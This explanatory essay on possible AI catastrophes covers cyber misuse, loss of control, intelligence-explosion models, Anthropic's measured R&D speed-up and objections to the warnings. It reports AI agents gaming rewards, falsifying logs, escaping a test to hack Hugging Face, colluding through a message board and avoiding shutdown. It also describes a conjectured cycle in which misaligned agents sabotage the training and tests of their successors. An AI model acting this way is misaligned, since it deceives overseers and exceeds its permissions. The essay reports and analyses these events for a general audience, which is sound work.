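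Criminals already use AI to break into computer systems. To cause a catastrophe, though, attackers would probably have to cut off power, water or payments across a large region for weeks, despite engineers' efforts to restore them, and no cyberattack has done that. Chan and colleagues think defenders may be able to keep pace with attackers, since AI can repair flaws as well as exploit them, although an organisation's own procedures can slow its defence.

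### Loss of control

Developers train an AI model largely by rewarding good results, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They can end up rewarding behaviour they never wanted, and the model needs no malice or consciousness to learn it. An agent rewarded for finishing a task may get the same reward for cheating as for honest work. An agent can't finish a task once it is switched off, so this training could also favour agents that avoid being switched off.

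Today's AI systems already sometimes disobey instructions, cheat and describe their work inaccurately. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face also tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. Testing does not reliably catch such tendencies. Standard tests recently failed to tell ordinary models from "Hacker-Opus", a model that its makers had trained to be misaligned, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI systems.

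The next step in the argument is that companies give such agents real power, and the evidence for this is also fairly good. Pistillo and colleagues divide AI research into doing the work, reviewing it and deciding what to do next. AI now does most of the work itself. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working on research and engineering at any one time, and by November its AI model, Claude, was writing more than 90% of the code the company adopted. AI is also taking over review. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them, which is at most about one in a million of all records. The monitors pick out suspicious records, so the 50 are not a random sample, but people are unlikely to see anything the monitors miss.

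People still make the big decisions, such as which research to pursue and whether to release a model, but they may not make them very independently. In one trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, 86% of participants' choices matched the option their AI agent had secretly been told to favour.

Companies also have a strong incentive to remove people from the process. Anthropic reports that about 80% of the time in Claude's working sessions is spent waiting for a human to respond. Removing that wait would shorten a session by four-fifths, while even infinitely fast agents would shorten it by only a fifth. A company that keeps people in the process while a rival doesn't would give up most of the possible time savings.

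The steps after this are conjecture. A misaligned agent that helps to train and test its successor could pass on its faults, for example by tampering with the training data, and could hide them by sabotaging the tests. The successor would be more capable and might do the same. Pistillo and colleagues call this a "misalignment cycle" and stress that it could begin without an intelligence explosion. They also quote METR's judgement from May 2026 that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, meaning copies that run without permission.

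Larger deployments might spread beyond the company's own computers and become very hard to remove. Chan and colleagues say the outcomes could, at the extreme, include human extinction. That last step is the hardest to explain, because software would need laboratories, weapons, factories or people who follow its instructions to kill or subdue billions of people. This route to catastrophe therefore depends on the other routes for its final steps.

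### Slow dependence on automated systems

People could also lose control even if every agent does what its owner asked. Organisations could come to depend on a few shared models and lose the skills to work without them. If one of those models then failed, or attackers disabled it, nobody could take over its work.

The early links have appeared at Ford and in the Polish bowel clinics. Ordinary software has already caused a shared failure. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and delaying operations in hospitals. Most organisations recovered within days because technicians could repair the machines by hand and pilots and surgeons still knew their jobs. A catastrophe would need a much longer failure, in services that people need to stay alive, after the people who could replace the system have gone,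 and there is no example of all three together.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a catastrophe that happens without any breakdown. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI took over most of these roles, institutions would need people less and could drift away from what people want without anyone deciding that they should. The theory is coherent, but there is little evidence for its first step, AI taking over most of these roles, because the known job losses affect only young people in a few occupations.

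### Concentration of power

A dictator could exploit the same change deliberately. Today anyone who wants to seize a country needs soldiers to carry out orders and officials to keep the state running, and coups often fail because too many of them refuse. Chan and colleagues warn that a state that automates these functions would need fewer people's consent. They also worry that a country could turn a modest lead in AI into a decisive military one, for instance in cyberspace, and that rivals who fear this might threaten or attack it first. That could start a war even if the feared advantage would never have materialised.

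Access to the best AI models is already unequal. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, AI companies use their best models internally before anyone else can, and METR's researchers have seen data on three Anthropic models that outperform any the public has seen. The idea that such a lead would let anyone overpower a government is conjecture. For now, leads are short. Edwards and Emberson (cited by Chan and colleagues) found in May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones.

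A four-month lead matters more when progress is faster. If AI advanced at ten times today's pace, a leader four months ahead would have a lead equal to more than three years of progress at the present rate.

### How an intelligence explosion would work

The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. The 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, is the fullest recent treatment. They focus on software because a company can use a better program almost at once, whereas new chips and factories take years to build.

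In this loop, AI systems add to the research workforce, and the larger workforce builds better AI systems, which add to it again. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one set of tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a researcher up to a working day. At that rate, OpenAI's computing power could do the work of 20 million full-time researchers, though Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would need no more computing power to run than today's models.

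More researchers do not guarantee faster progress, because the easy discoveries come first. The model sets these two effects against each other. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the amount of research effort. Quality then improves at the rate

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers speed up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate one another's work. β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, research effort grows in proportion to quality, because a program that needs half the computing power lets a company run twice as many copies. The percentage growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β).

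The ratio λ/β, called the returns to research effort (r), is the number of times software quality eventually doubles when research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each improvement adds enough research effort to make the next one come sooner, but if r is below 1, the problems get harder faster than the workforce grows.

Suppose that λ is 1, and that the first doubling of software quality takes six months and also doubles the number of AI researchers. If r is 0.5, then β is 2 and the problems become four times as hard. With twice as many researchers, the next doubling takes a year. If r is 1.5, then β is two-thirds and the problems become about 1.6 times as hard, so the next doubling takes about 4.8 months.

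| Doubling of software quality | Months if r = 0.5 | Months if r = 1 | Months if r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Second | 12 | 6 | 4.8 |
| Third | 24 | 6 | 3.8 |
| Fourth | 48 | 6 | 3.0 |
| Fifth | 96 | 6 | 2.4 |
| Total | 186 | 30 | 20 |

In all three columns, the software ends up 32 times as good as at the start, but this takes more than 15 years in the first column and less than two in the last. Even with r = 0.5, the software keeps improving by the same amount each month, though that amount is a smaller and smaller percentage of what already exists.

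Nobody can yet measure r after full automation, so researchers estimate it from past data. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill compared growth in research effort with progress in three branches of AI research and found central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% ranges are wide: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of them extend below 1, so the data for those branches are compatible with progress that fades.

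Chan and colleagues then calculate how fast progress would be if the central estimates held. Averaged over the three branches, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, which means that each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. Training efficiency, one measure of software quality, currently doubles about every 4.5 months. Starting at that pace, and counting from when AI can do all of the research rather than from today, nine doublings would take about 17 months. By the end, progress would be more than ten times as fast as it is now, so a year's worth at the present pace would take about five weeks.

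The value of λ in this calculation, 1.40, looks high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the speed of progress, whereas λ is at most 1 in the standard version of the theory, as described in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026). Setting λ to 1 while keeping r the same lengthens the 17 months to about 23, but progress still accelerates.

The equation has a more serious problem if the doublings continue. Since each takes 76% as long as the one before, infinitely many would take only about 19 months and make the software infinitely good. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this. The equation must fail at some point, and the practical question is whether that happens after two doublings or ten.

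### Four things that could slow it down

The first friction is diminishing returns, which r is meant to capture. But the historical estimates come from years when companies were also using far more computing power every year, so some of the progress that Ho and Whitfill credit to researchers may have come from the added computing power. In that case, r would be lower once computing power stopped growing so quickly. Other errors make the estimates of r too low. Most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, and they treat a better researcher as equivalent to a larger number of mediocre ones, which may understate what a brilliant one can do.

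Computing power and data could both run short. Testing new ideas uses the same scarce chips as everything else. The limited evidence suggests that an explosion in AI progress driven by software alone would be impossible if experiments had to grow in step with the largest models. Computing power would be much less of a limit if small experiments reliably predicted what works at large scale, but nobody has settled whether they do. The supply of human writing on the internet will probably grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, models can practise on problems whose answers a computer can check, but in biology they might have to wait for cells to grow.

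As AI automated more of the research process, the remaining tasks would increasingly limit its speed. If AI made 90% of the process instantaneous and people did the other 10% at their usual speed, the whole process would be only ten times as fast. A theoretical study by Tom Davidson and colleagues suggests that an explosion could still happen if the automated share rose quickly enough, but the study assumed AI could also improve hardware. There are hardly any data on which tasks would be hard to automate.

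Training a frontier model can take three months or more, but in the run by Chan and colleagues, the ninth doubling would take only about two weeks. Each long training run would therefore have to bring several doublings at once, or most of the gains would have to come from improving existing models. Ord thinks the friction from slow processes like this is neglected. He shows that growth cannot become infinite in a finite time unless the time each cycle of improvement takes shrinks towards zero, however large each improvement is. Progress could still become extremely fast before reaching that limit.

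### Has the loop begun?

The best evidence comes from METR, whose researchers worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and interviewed about 15 employees. On 5 November they reported that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considers any multiple from 1.3 to 3 possible. On an index that Anthropic compiles from many tests, the rate of improvement since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

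The result depends a good deal on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of analysing the tests give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. A figure of 1.1 would leave almost nothing to explain. The index also favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the past year look fast by comparison.

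METR is confident that Anthropic's speedup did not come from expanding its computing power faster than before. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, rather than twice that pace. People still direct the research and mostly use AI as an assistant, although The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as seeing "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon".

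Individual employees report far bigger gains. In informal polls, those with access to the best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, which METR treats as very weak evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code per day, but said this almost certainly overstated the true gain. If staff really were many times faster at some tasks while the company as a whole was only twice as fast, something else must be holding it back. One would expect delays from things like experiments, training runs and the need to agree on what to do.

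Outsiders cannot fully check any of this. METR states in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. Both reasons are plausible, though commercial sensitivity is also a convenient reason for a company about to sell shares. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, but they give it free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

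Anthropic's own statements had been more cautious. Its safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which the company meets if its models improve twice as fast as in the best sustained period before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its August risk report, the company said it did not believe its models had reached that threshold. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the company put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document about the model's abilities and risks. In a later card for a smaller model, it put the figure at 1.7. By early November, the company wrote in the papers for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

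These figures are closer than they look, since METR's range easily includes 1.5 and 1.7. METR says its own number is higher than 1.7 because it counted newer models that the public has not seen. The disagreement is mainly about whether a measured speed-up a little below two, with a wide margin of error, counts as a doubling. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks that Anthropic has already passed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the investigation. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already passed the threshold. In May, METR (2026) had already found that an earlier Anthropic report on the same risk did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because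 the report drew on a small staff survey.

Public evidence alone would have suggested less acceleration. In the spring of 2026, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. Outside estimates placed Mythos, Anthropic's newest model at the time, on the existing trend of a public index. The acceleration is much clearer when unreleased models are included, so the public may learn of any further acceleration months late.

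No one knows yet whether r is above 1. Handing a task to AI can speed up research once, so a company that hands over more tasks each month will accelerate for a while even if r is low. An intelligence explosion requires research to keep accelerating without more people or computing power, and Anthropic has been adding computing power throughout. Chan and colleagues wrote in September that the gains from automation were not yet large enough for an intelligence explosion but were probably approaching that level.

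### When could AI take over the research?

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and according to Pistillo and colleagues, frontier companies expect AI to be developing its own successors without people in 2027 or 2028. These dates are partly business goals. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, gives an independent forecast of when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. He did so seven months before METR's assessment, which has led some people to expect an earlier date. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

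METR saw no major obstacle that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that finding, because its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the investigation. Anthropic removed the analysis of those obstacles from the public version, so other researchers can't judge how strong that analysis is.

Small differences in the assumed trend also shift the date by years. Chan and colleagues mention extrapolations in which AI can complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. These rely on METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, which doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. If a model can now do a task that takes an expert eight hours, it needs six more doublings to handle a project of about 500 hours, or three months of full-time work. That would take a year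 and a half at the recent pace and three and a half years at the older one.

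## What are the strongest arguments that the warnings are overstated?

Forecasts that AI research will be automated in 2027 or 2028 depend on recent trends continuing. Many experts doubt they will, or think the trends matter less than the forecasters suppose. Others question the motives of the people giving the warnings, or think slowing AI down would do more harm than good.

### No one has a roadmap

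The boldest objection comes from six philosophers and computer scientists, who argue in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2026) that any rational estimate of p(doom), the probability of an AI apocalypse, should be "minuscule". In their view, the case for worry assumes that companies will soon build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all mental work at least as well as people, and nobody can say how to do that. Chan and colleagues, who predict an intelligence explosion, do not specify what advances it would take. Progress could stall without better hardware or data, or without a new discovery in cognitive science. The critics add that anyone who knew how to build AGI would have built it already. The companies are therefore counting on AI systems to find the way by themselves, and the critics see no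 evidence that the systems can do this beyond their ability to write and debug code.

The bottlenecks are real possibilities, but Hattiangadi and colleagues draw too strong a conclusion from them. They first conclude that imminent AGI is "highly uncertain", and shortly afterwards that the probability of doom is "vanishingly slim", which doesn't follow. Suppose the chance of catastrophe would be 5% if AGI arrived within ten years. The chance of AGI in that time would have to be below 2% to keep the risk from AGI below one in a thousand. Anyone that confident needs a reason to think the obstacles will hold, and a list of possible obstacles doesn't provide one.

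Inventors have often worked without a roadmap, and the lack of one doesn't show whether a technology is close or decades away. Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and the two of them flew in 1903. Physicists have been working on fusion power since the 1950s, and no fusion plant sells electricity yet.

Critics also doubt that machines could work out how to build something their makers can't. AlphaGo learned by playing and beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, although its programmers could not play at that level or write down how to. So a machine can find what its makers don't know, but this does not show that AI will invent AGI, because AI research is much harder to score than a board game. Some catastrophes, such as an engineered epidemic or a government automating its army and police, also would not require AGI.

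Each side in this debate tries to put the burden of proof on the other, which a commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten called "null hypothesis football". The critics' objection that steps towards AGI are missing is most useful against precise dates. Someone who is sure that AGI will arrive in 2028 should explain how those steps will be completed by then, but someone who puts the chance at one in ten has already allowed for the possibility that they won't be.

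### AI as a normal technology

Other critics accept that AI will keep improving but expect its effects to come slowly. The best-known statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. In their view, a normal technology can still be important, as electricity and the internet are. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

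AI as Normal Technology argues that a new capability takes a long time to affect society, because companies first have to build products with it, firms have to reorganise their work and regulators have to be satisfied. A shorter guide on the blog of the same name concludes that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it. On this view, people have many chances to intervene, so rapid growth in capabilities is less worrying. The slow uptake among American firms fits this well. Even the writer Derek Thompson, who is far more worried about AI's dangers, agreed in spring 2026 that economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5%, much as one would expect from a normal technology.

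But criminals can adopt AI quickly, because they need no retraining programme or regulator's approval. Kapoor and Narayanan made this point themselves in May 2026. They apply the argument from slow adoption to jobs, but for misuse they rely on society's ability to strengthen its defences as fast as attackers improve. Adoption is also fast inside the AI companies, where a better model can change research within weeks.

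The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test, before any deployment, and it led the two authors to revise their view. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published that September, says they had paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and test AI, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. It also says they had underplayed how uneven AI's abilities are, and so underestimated how quickly AI could improve in a field such as cybersecurity.

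They think they were more accurate in another prediction, that warning signs would appear while AI was still weak. The agents' behaviour became public while the agents were far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces. This is somewhat reassuring, although OpenAI was slow to notice the agents.

This camp and the alarmed one disagree less than their slogans suggest. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research ends in disaster, appeared in the same month as the original essay, and its main authors work at the AI Futures Project. In November 2025 the two groups published a joint article in *Asterisk* magazine. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until something like strong AGI appeared, and that strong AGI, if it came soon, would not be normal. They also agreed that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion. They still disagree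 about whether such systems are years or decades away.

Critics of the thesis make similar concessions. In *AI is not normal technology*, a long reply on the forum LessWrong, the writer grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to the word "normal" because the thesis seems to allow for systems that think much as people do.

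The thesis is a good reason to doubt that AI will cause mass unemployment within a year or two, but it applies much less to a company that uses its best model to build the next one.

### Did the agents at OpenAI rebel?

Much of the alarm in 2026 goes back to the July break-in, which began during an OpenAI test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a practice target through a particular flaw and bring back a piece of data as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, because nobody could exploit the flaw in the required way. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks. Those agents came across traces of other agents in a shared system for installing software and started leaving messages there.

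Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the proof without doing the task. But their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to read the record of their work and reject any proof obtained in the wrong way, so hundreds of them worked on deceiving it. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never built the check that the agents were trying to beat.

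This looks less like a revolt than like what Hattiangadi and colleagues call reward hacking, which means doing a task in a way its designers did not intend. They point out that even robot vacuum cleaners do it. They argue that the models have no intentions in the human sense and that OpenAI bears full responsibility. The company had trained the models to be highly persistent, removed many safeguards and left the models running for weeks with too little supervision.

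Security specialists took a similar view. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) quotes Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits, who called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". The AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* reports that Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, thinks very basic engineering practice would have prevented the episode.

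The choice of words could also affect who pays for the damage. A US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are investigating the incident. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warn that investigators who focus on the models' behaviour and neglect managers' decisions could end up helping the company defend itself.

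The critics are right about who is responsible, but that doesn't lower the risk, because software can do great damage without intent. Silicon Prairies' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* compares the incident with the Morris worm of November 1988, a program that a graduate student wrote to measure the size of the early internet. Because of a bug, it spread to about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network, and brought them to a halt.

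In one respect, the critics' reading is more worrying than hostility would be. Developers could try to find and retrain a few hostile models, but if persistent problem-solvers break rules when they can't succeed honestly, any capable agent might do so when given a hard enough task. Companies will keep training agents to be persistent because customers don't want to pay for one that gives up.

There is evidence that the behaviour is not limited to one badly run test. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that in May, before the break-in, METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions. Some had escaped from test environments, and others had invented results or covered their tracks. OpenAI also said that its agents cheated in tests unrelated to hacking, including one involving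 a protein database and another involving a spreadsheet. Newsbeast's *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI συντονίστηκαν μόνοι τους* reports that Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies the behaviour of AI agents, suspects a deeper cause.

The comparison with vacuum cleaners also fails here, because some agents noted that their next move was outside their instructions and then made it, and some looked for ways to falsify the log. Wijk and colleagues found falsified passages in about 7% of the records they examined, all small in scale. The agents were trying to fool a scoring program, but the records would also have fooled a person who relied on them.

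Some warnings also go further than the evidence. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). There is no scale for measuring this. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) notes that the agents reached the open internet but never copied themselves out of OpenAI's computers. The company could still switch them off once it understood what was happening, and a takeover would require agents that survive elsewhere.

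The inquiry was also incomplete. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, OpenAI dictated its terms and limited it to the week of the attack. The investigators had to rely on AI to read most of the records, and Hjalmar Wijk said the AI tended to be "very credulous" about the agents' own explanations.

The two readings lead to different laws. The day after OpenAI announced the breach, two members of Congress introduced a bill that would require large AI companies to be able to shut their systems down. Klonick objects that this treats the machine as too powerful, when the problem was a careless company. She would rather have compulsory incident reports, independent audits of how companies contain their tests, and liability for harm to outsiders. The ability to shut systems down would have been little use in early July, because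 nobody at OpenAI knew then that a system needed to be shut down. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that known methods of control would have prevented the breach, but they do not think the same methods will be enough for more capable agents.

### Who gains from the warnings?

Klonick also thinks OpenAI's apology served as an advertisement, because a system that hacks a real company by accident must be very capable. Hugging Face, the company that was hacked, even joined OpenAI's programme for trusted users of its defensive tools. The historian Lee Vinsel calls this criti-hype, meaning criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims without question and so helps to sell its products. Klonick suggests that OpenAI used the breach to its advantage shortly before an expected sale of shares, not that it staged the breach. A columnist for the online magazine Salon more bluntly called such talk "an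 accountability sink coupled with an investor pitch", since it implies that nobody is to blame if the machine did it.

Regulation could also favour the leading companies, since they can afford auditors and lawyers more easily than newcomers can. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that when Altman, Amodei and Musk all called for slower development, they met with scepticism because they have usually taken different sides on regulation.

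If an executive would warn of a danger whether or not it was real, his warning is not evidence for or against it. But many of those who warn about AI have less to gain. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. Such people may still enjoy the attention, and campaign groups that warn of extinction depend on donors who fear it. Even so, a costly resignation is hard to explain as marketing for the company the person left.

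Most of the companies' lobbying has been against regulation, which also counts against the theory that they want favourable rules. The theory is more plausible for Anthropic, one of the few exceptions, than for the industry as a whole. OpenAI lost time and presumably money through its September pause and its cancelled release, though both interruptions were too short to prove much about its sincerity. The sceptics have interests of their own. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, for example, runs a business that depends on the free distribution of AI models.

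Motives matter most when outsiders cannot check a claim, such as a company's description of what an unreleased model can do. They matter less for the records of the July attack, which people outside OpenAI have read. Those people were not fully independent, since they used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free. They also admit that while editing their report, they knew it might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again. If that affected the report, it probably made it milder.

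### Earlier false alarms

AI researchers have a poor record of predicting what their own inventions will do. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because within five years, or perhaps ten, AI would read scans better than they could. Ten years later, hospitals are still hiring radiologists. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model that Amodei helped create, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce spam and fake news. It released the model nine months later and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

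Researchers have tried to count false alarms in other fields, where warnings have a longer history. *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner, 2013), written for the European Environment Agency, examined cases where regulators had supposedly acted against a minor or nonexistent risk. It built on *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007), which drew on interviews with specialists in regulation and a search of the science policy literature for anything that someone had called a false alarm. Only four of the resulting 88 cases met the researchers' definition: the American response to swine flu in 1976, a scare over a maize disease, and the restrictions on saccharin and on food irradiation. In most of the others, the risk was real or still uncertain, or the authorities had never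 regulated it.

The figure of four out of 88 does not show how often alarms are false, which weakens it as an argument for heeding them. The researchers started with a list of complaints about warnings, rather than a list of all warnings, and checked how many of the complaints held up. They could not count a wrong prediction that no regulator had acted on, such as the biologist Paul Ehrlich's forecast in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, also objected that Hansen and his colleagues had labelled many highly uncertain risks as real although nobody had shown any harm.

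Food irradiation is a clear example of a false alarm. Radiation kills bacteria in food, much as heat does in pasteurisation. From 1958 American law treated it as a food additive, so each use needed approval, and public fear kept most irradiated food off the shelves. In 1980 an international expert committee concluded that food treated with doses of up to 10 kilograys, enough for most purposes, was safe to eat. In the meantime, people had kept catching salmonella from food that irradiation could have made safe.

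Nuclear power may be a much more expensive example. Works in Progress' *How p-hacking built the world's most expensive safety regime* argues that research does not show that small, spread-out doses of radiation cause cancer, and that rules based on the fear that they do have made nuclear electricity needlessly expensive. Many radiation scientists disagree, and a large 2023 study of nuclear workers found that cancer deaths rose with dose even at low doses. Specialists still don't agree on whether the alarm was false, even with seventy years of data.

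Successful precautions can also make a warning look foolish. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, the European Environment Agency first searched for false alarms for an earlier report and found none strong enough to include. It did think the millennium bug might be worth examining. Programmers had spent years correcting the way computers stored dates, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, which could mean that the danger was imaginary or that the repairs worked.

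It can make sense to obey a warning system that is usually wrong if it can be tested and acting on its warnings is fairly cheap. Hindustan Times' *Earlier volcano warnings could mean more false alarms* describes a forecasting program tested on past eruptions at Whakaari in New Zealand, where a sudden eruption killed 22 people in 2019. The program anticipated four of five eruptions, with about 15 days of false warnings a year. Looking at several volcanoes, the researchers estimated that acting on such warnings could reduce preventable losses by 30% to 90%. Nobody can test a forecast of extinction from AI against past cases, and slowing down a whole industry costs far more than closing an island for two weeks.

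Past false alarms are a reason to ask for evidence with each new warning. OpenAI offered little evidence for its worry about GPT-2 in 2019, but by the autumn of 2026 investigators had more than a thousand records of AI agents breaking rules.

### Crises before extinction

Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who advises companies and governments on risk, accepts that AI is dangerous but thinks people fear the wrong thing. In GZERO Media's *The AI risks being ignored* (2026), he contrasts p(doom) with what he calls p(crisis), the chance that AI will contribute to dangerous events in the near future. He considers this nearly certain. His examples are cyberattacks, ransomware, biological weapons and disrupted markets, and he says they are already happening on a small but significant scale. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, quoted in Salon, goes further. She thinks talk of a "machine-god" is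 meant to distract people from weapons that already use AI and from bosses who use it as an excuse to fire workers.

Bremmer is plainly right about cyberattacks, but biological weapons fit his list less well. Nobody has shown that AI has helped anyone use a biological weapon, and the trial with 153 novices found no clear advantage from the AI models of 2025. An engineered epidemic could also kill millions, so it belongs with the catastrophes as much as with the crises.

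Many of the same remedies, such as incident reports, outside audits and better computer security, would help against both ransomware gangs and agents that escape from a test. The two fears call for different action when a company develops a much more capable model and doesn't release it. A government that cared only about present crises might see nothing to regulate, because the model would have no customers or victims.

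Bremmer's ranking is sound for a hospital manager or a finance minister planning next year's budget, but it doesn't hold if the nearer dangers lead to the larger one. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, finds it more troubling that criminals may soon launch swarms of agents on purpose, with advantages that the July swarm lacked. Such an attack would begin as one of Bremmer's crises, and nobody can predict how far it would spread.

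### Lives lost by waiting

Delaying AI could also cause deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could eventually prevent one death in a hundred, each year of delay would lead to about 600,000 more deaths, though nobody could identify which ones. Some people who warn about AI believe its benefits could be far larger, and Amodei hopes that it will one day eliminate most disease.

Some of AI's benefits have already arrived. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI found 29% more breast cancers than those who followed the usual procedure of two people reading each scan. A health service that delays using AI for five years out of general unease will miss cancers it could have found.

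But that is an argument against slow adoption of a tested tool, and it has little bearing on how fast to develop frontier models. Most proposals to limit the pace of frontier development would leave existing medical software alone. A year's pause in building more capable models could still delay a future cure by a year, if those models would have discovered it. The delay would be shorter if something else also limited progress, such as a shortage of clinical trials to test all the drugs that AI proposed.

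Kapoor and Narayanan make a more practical case against restrictions. A ban on releasing a model penalises everyone who would have used it well in order to stop a few who wouldn't, and it might not stop those few for long. Governments could limit the spread of nuclear weapons because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but AI has no comparable bottleneck and rivals can match the best models within months. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather strengthen defences, though they think testing models before release could give defenders useful time to prepare.

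The argument from lost lives is also hard to reconcile with some of the other objections. If nobody knows how to build AGI, slowing the attempt cannot delay many cures. If organisations take decades to absorb a new technology, hospitals still have years of work to do with the tools they already own. Waiting loses the most lives if AI is about to become enormously powerful, which is probably also when the danger is highest. A delay that lowered the chance of human extinction by one in ten thousand would save about 800,000 lives on average, more than the 600,000 lost by waiting. Both figures rest on guesses, and a slightly different guess about the risk would reverse the answer.

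## How likely do experts think an AI catastrophe is, and how reliable are their estimates?

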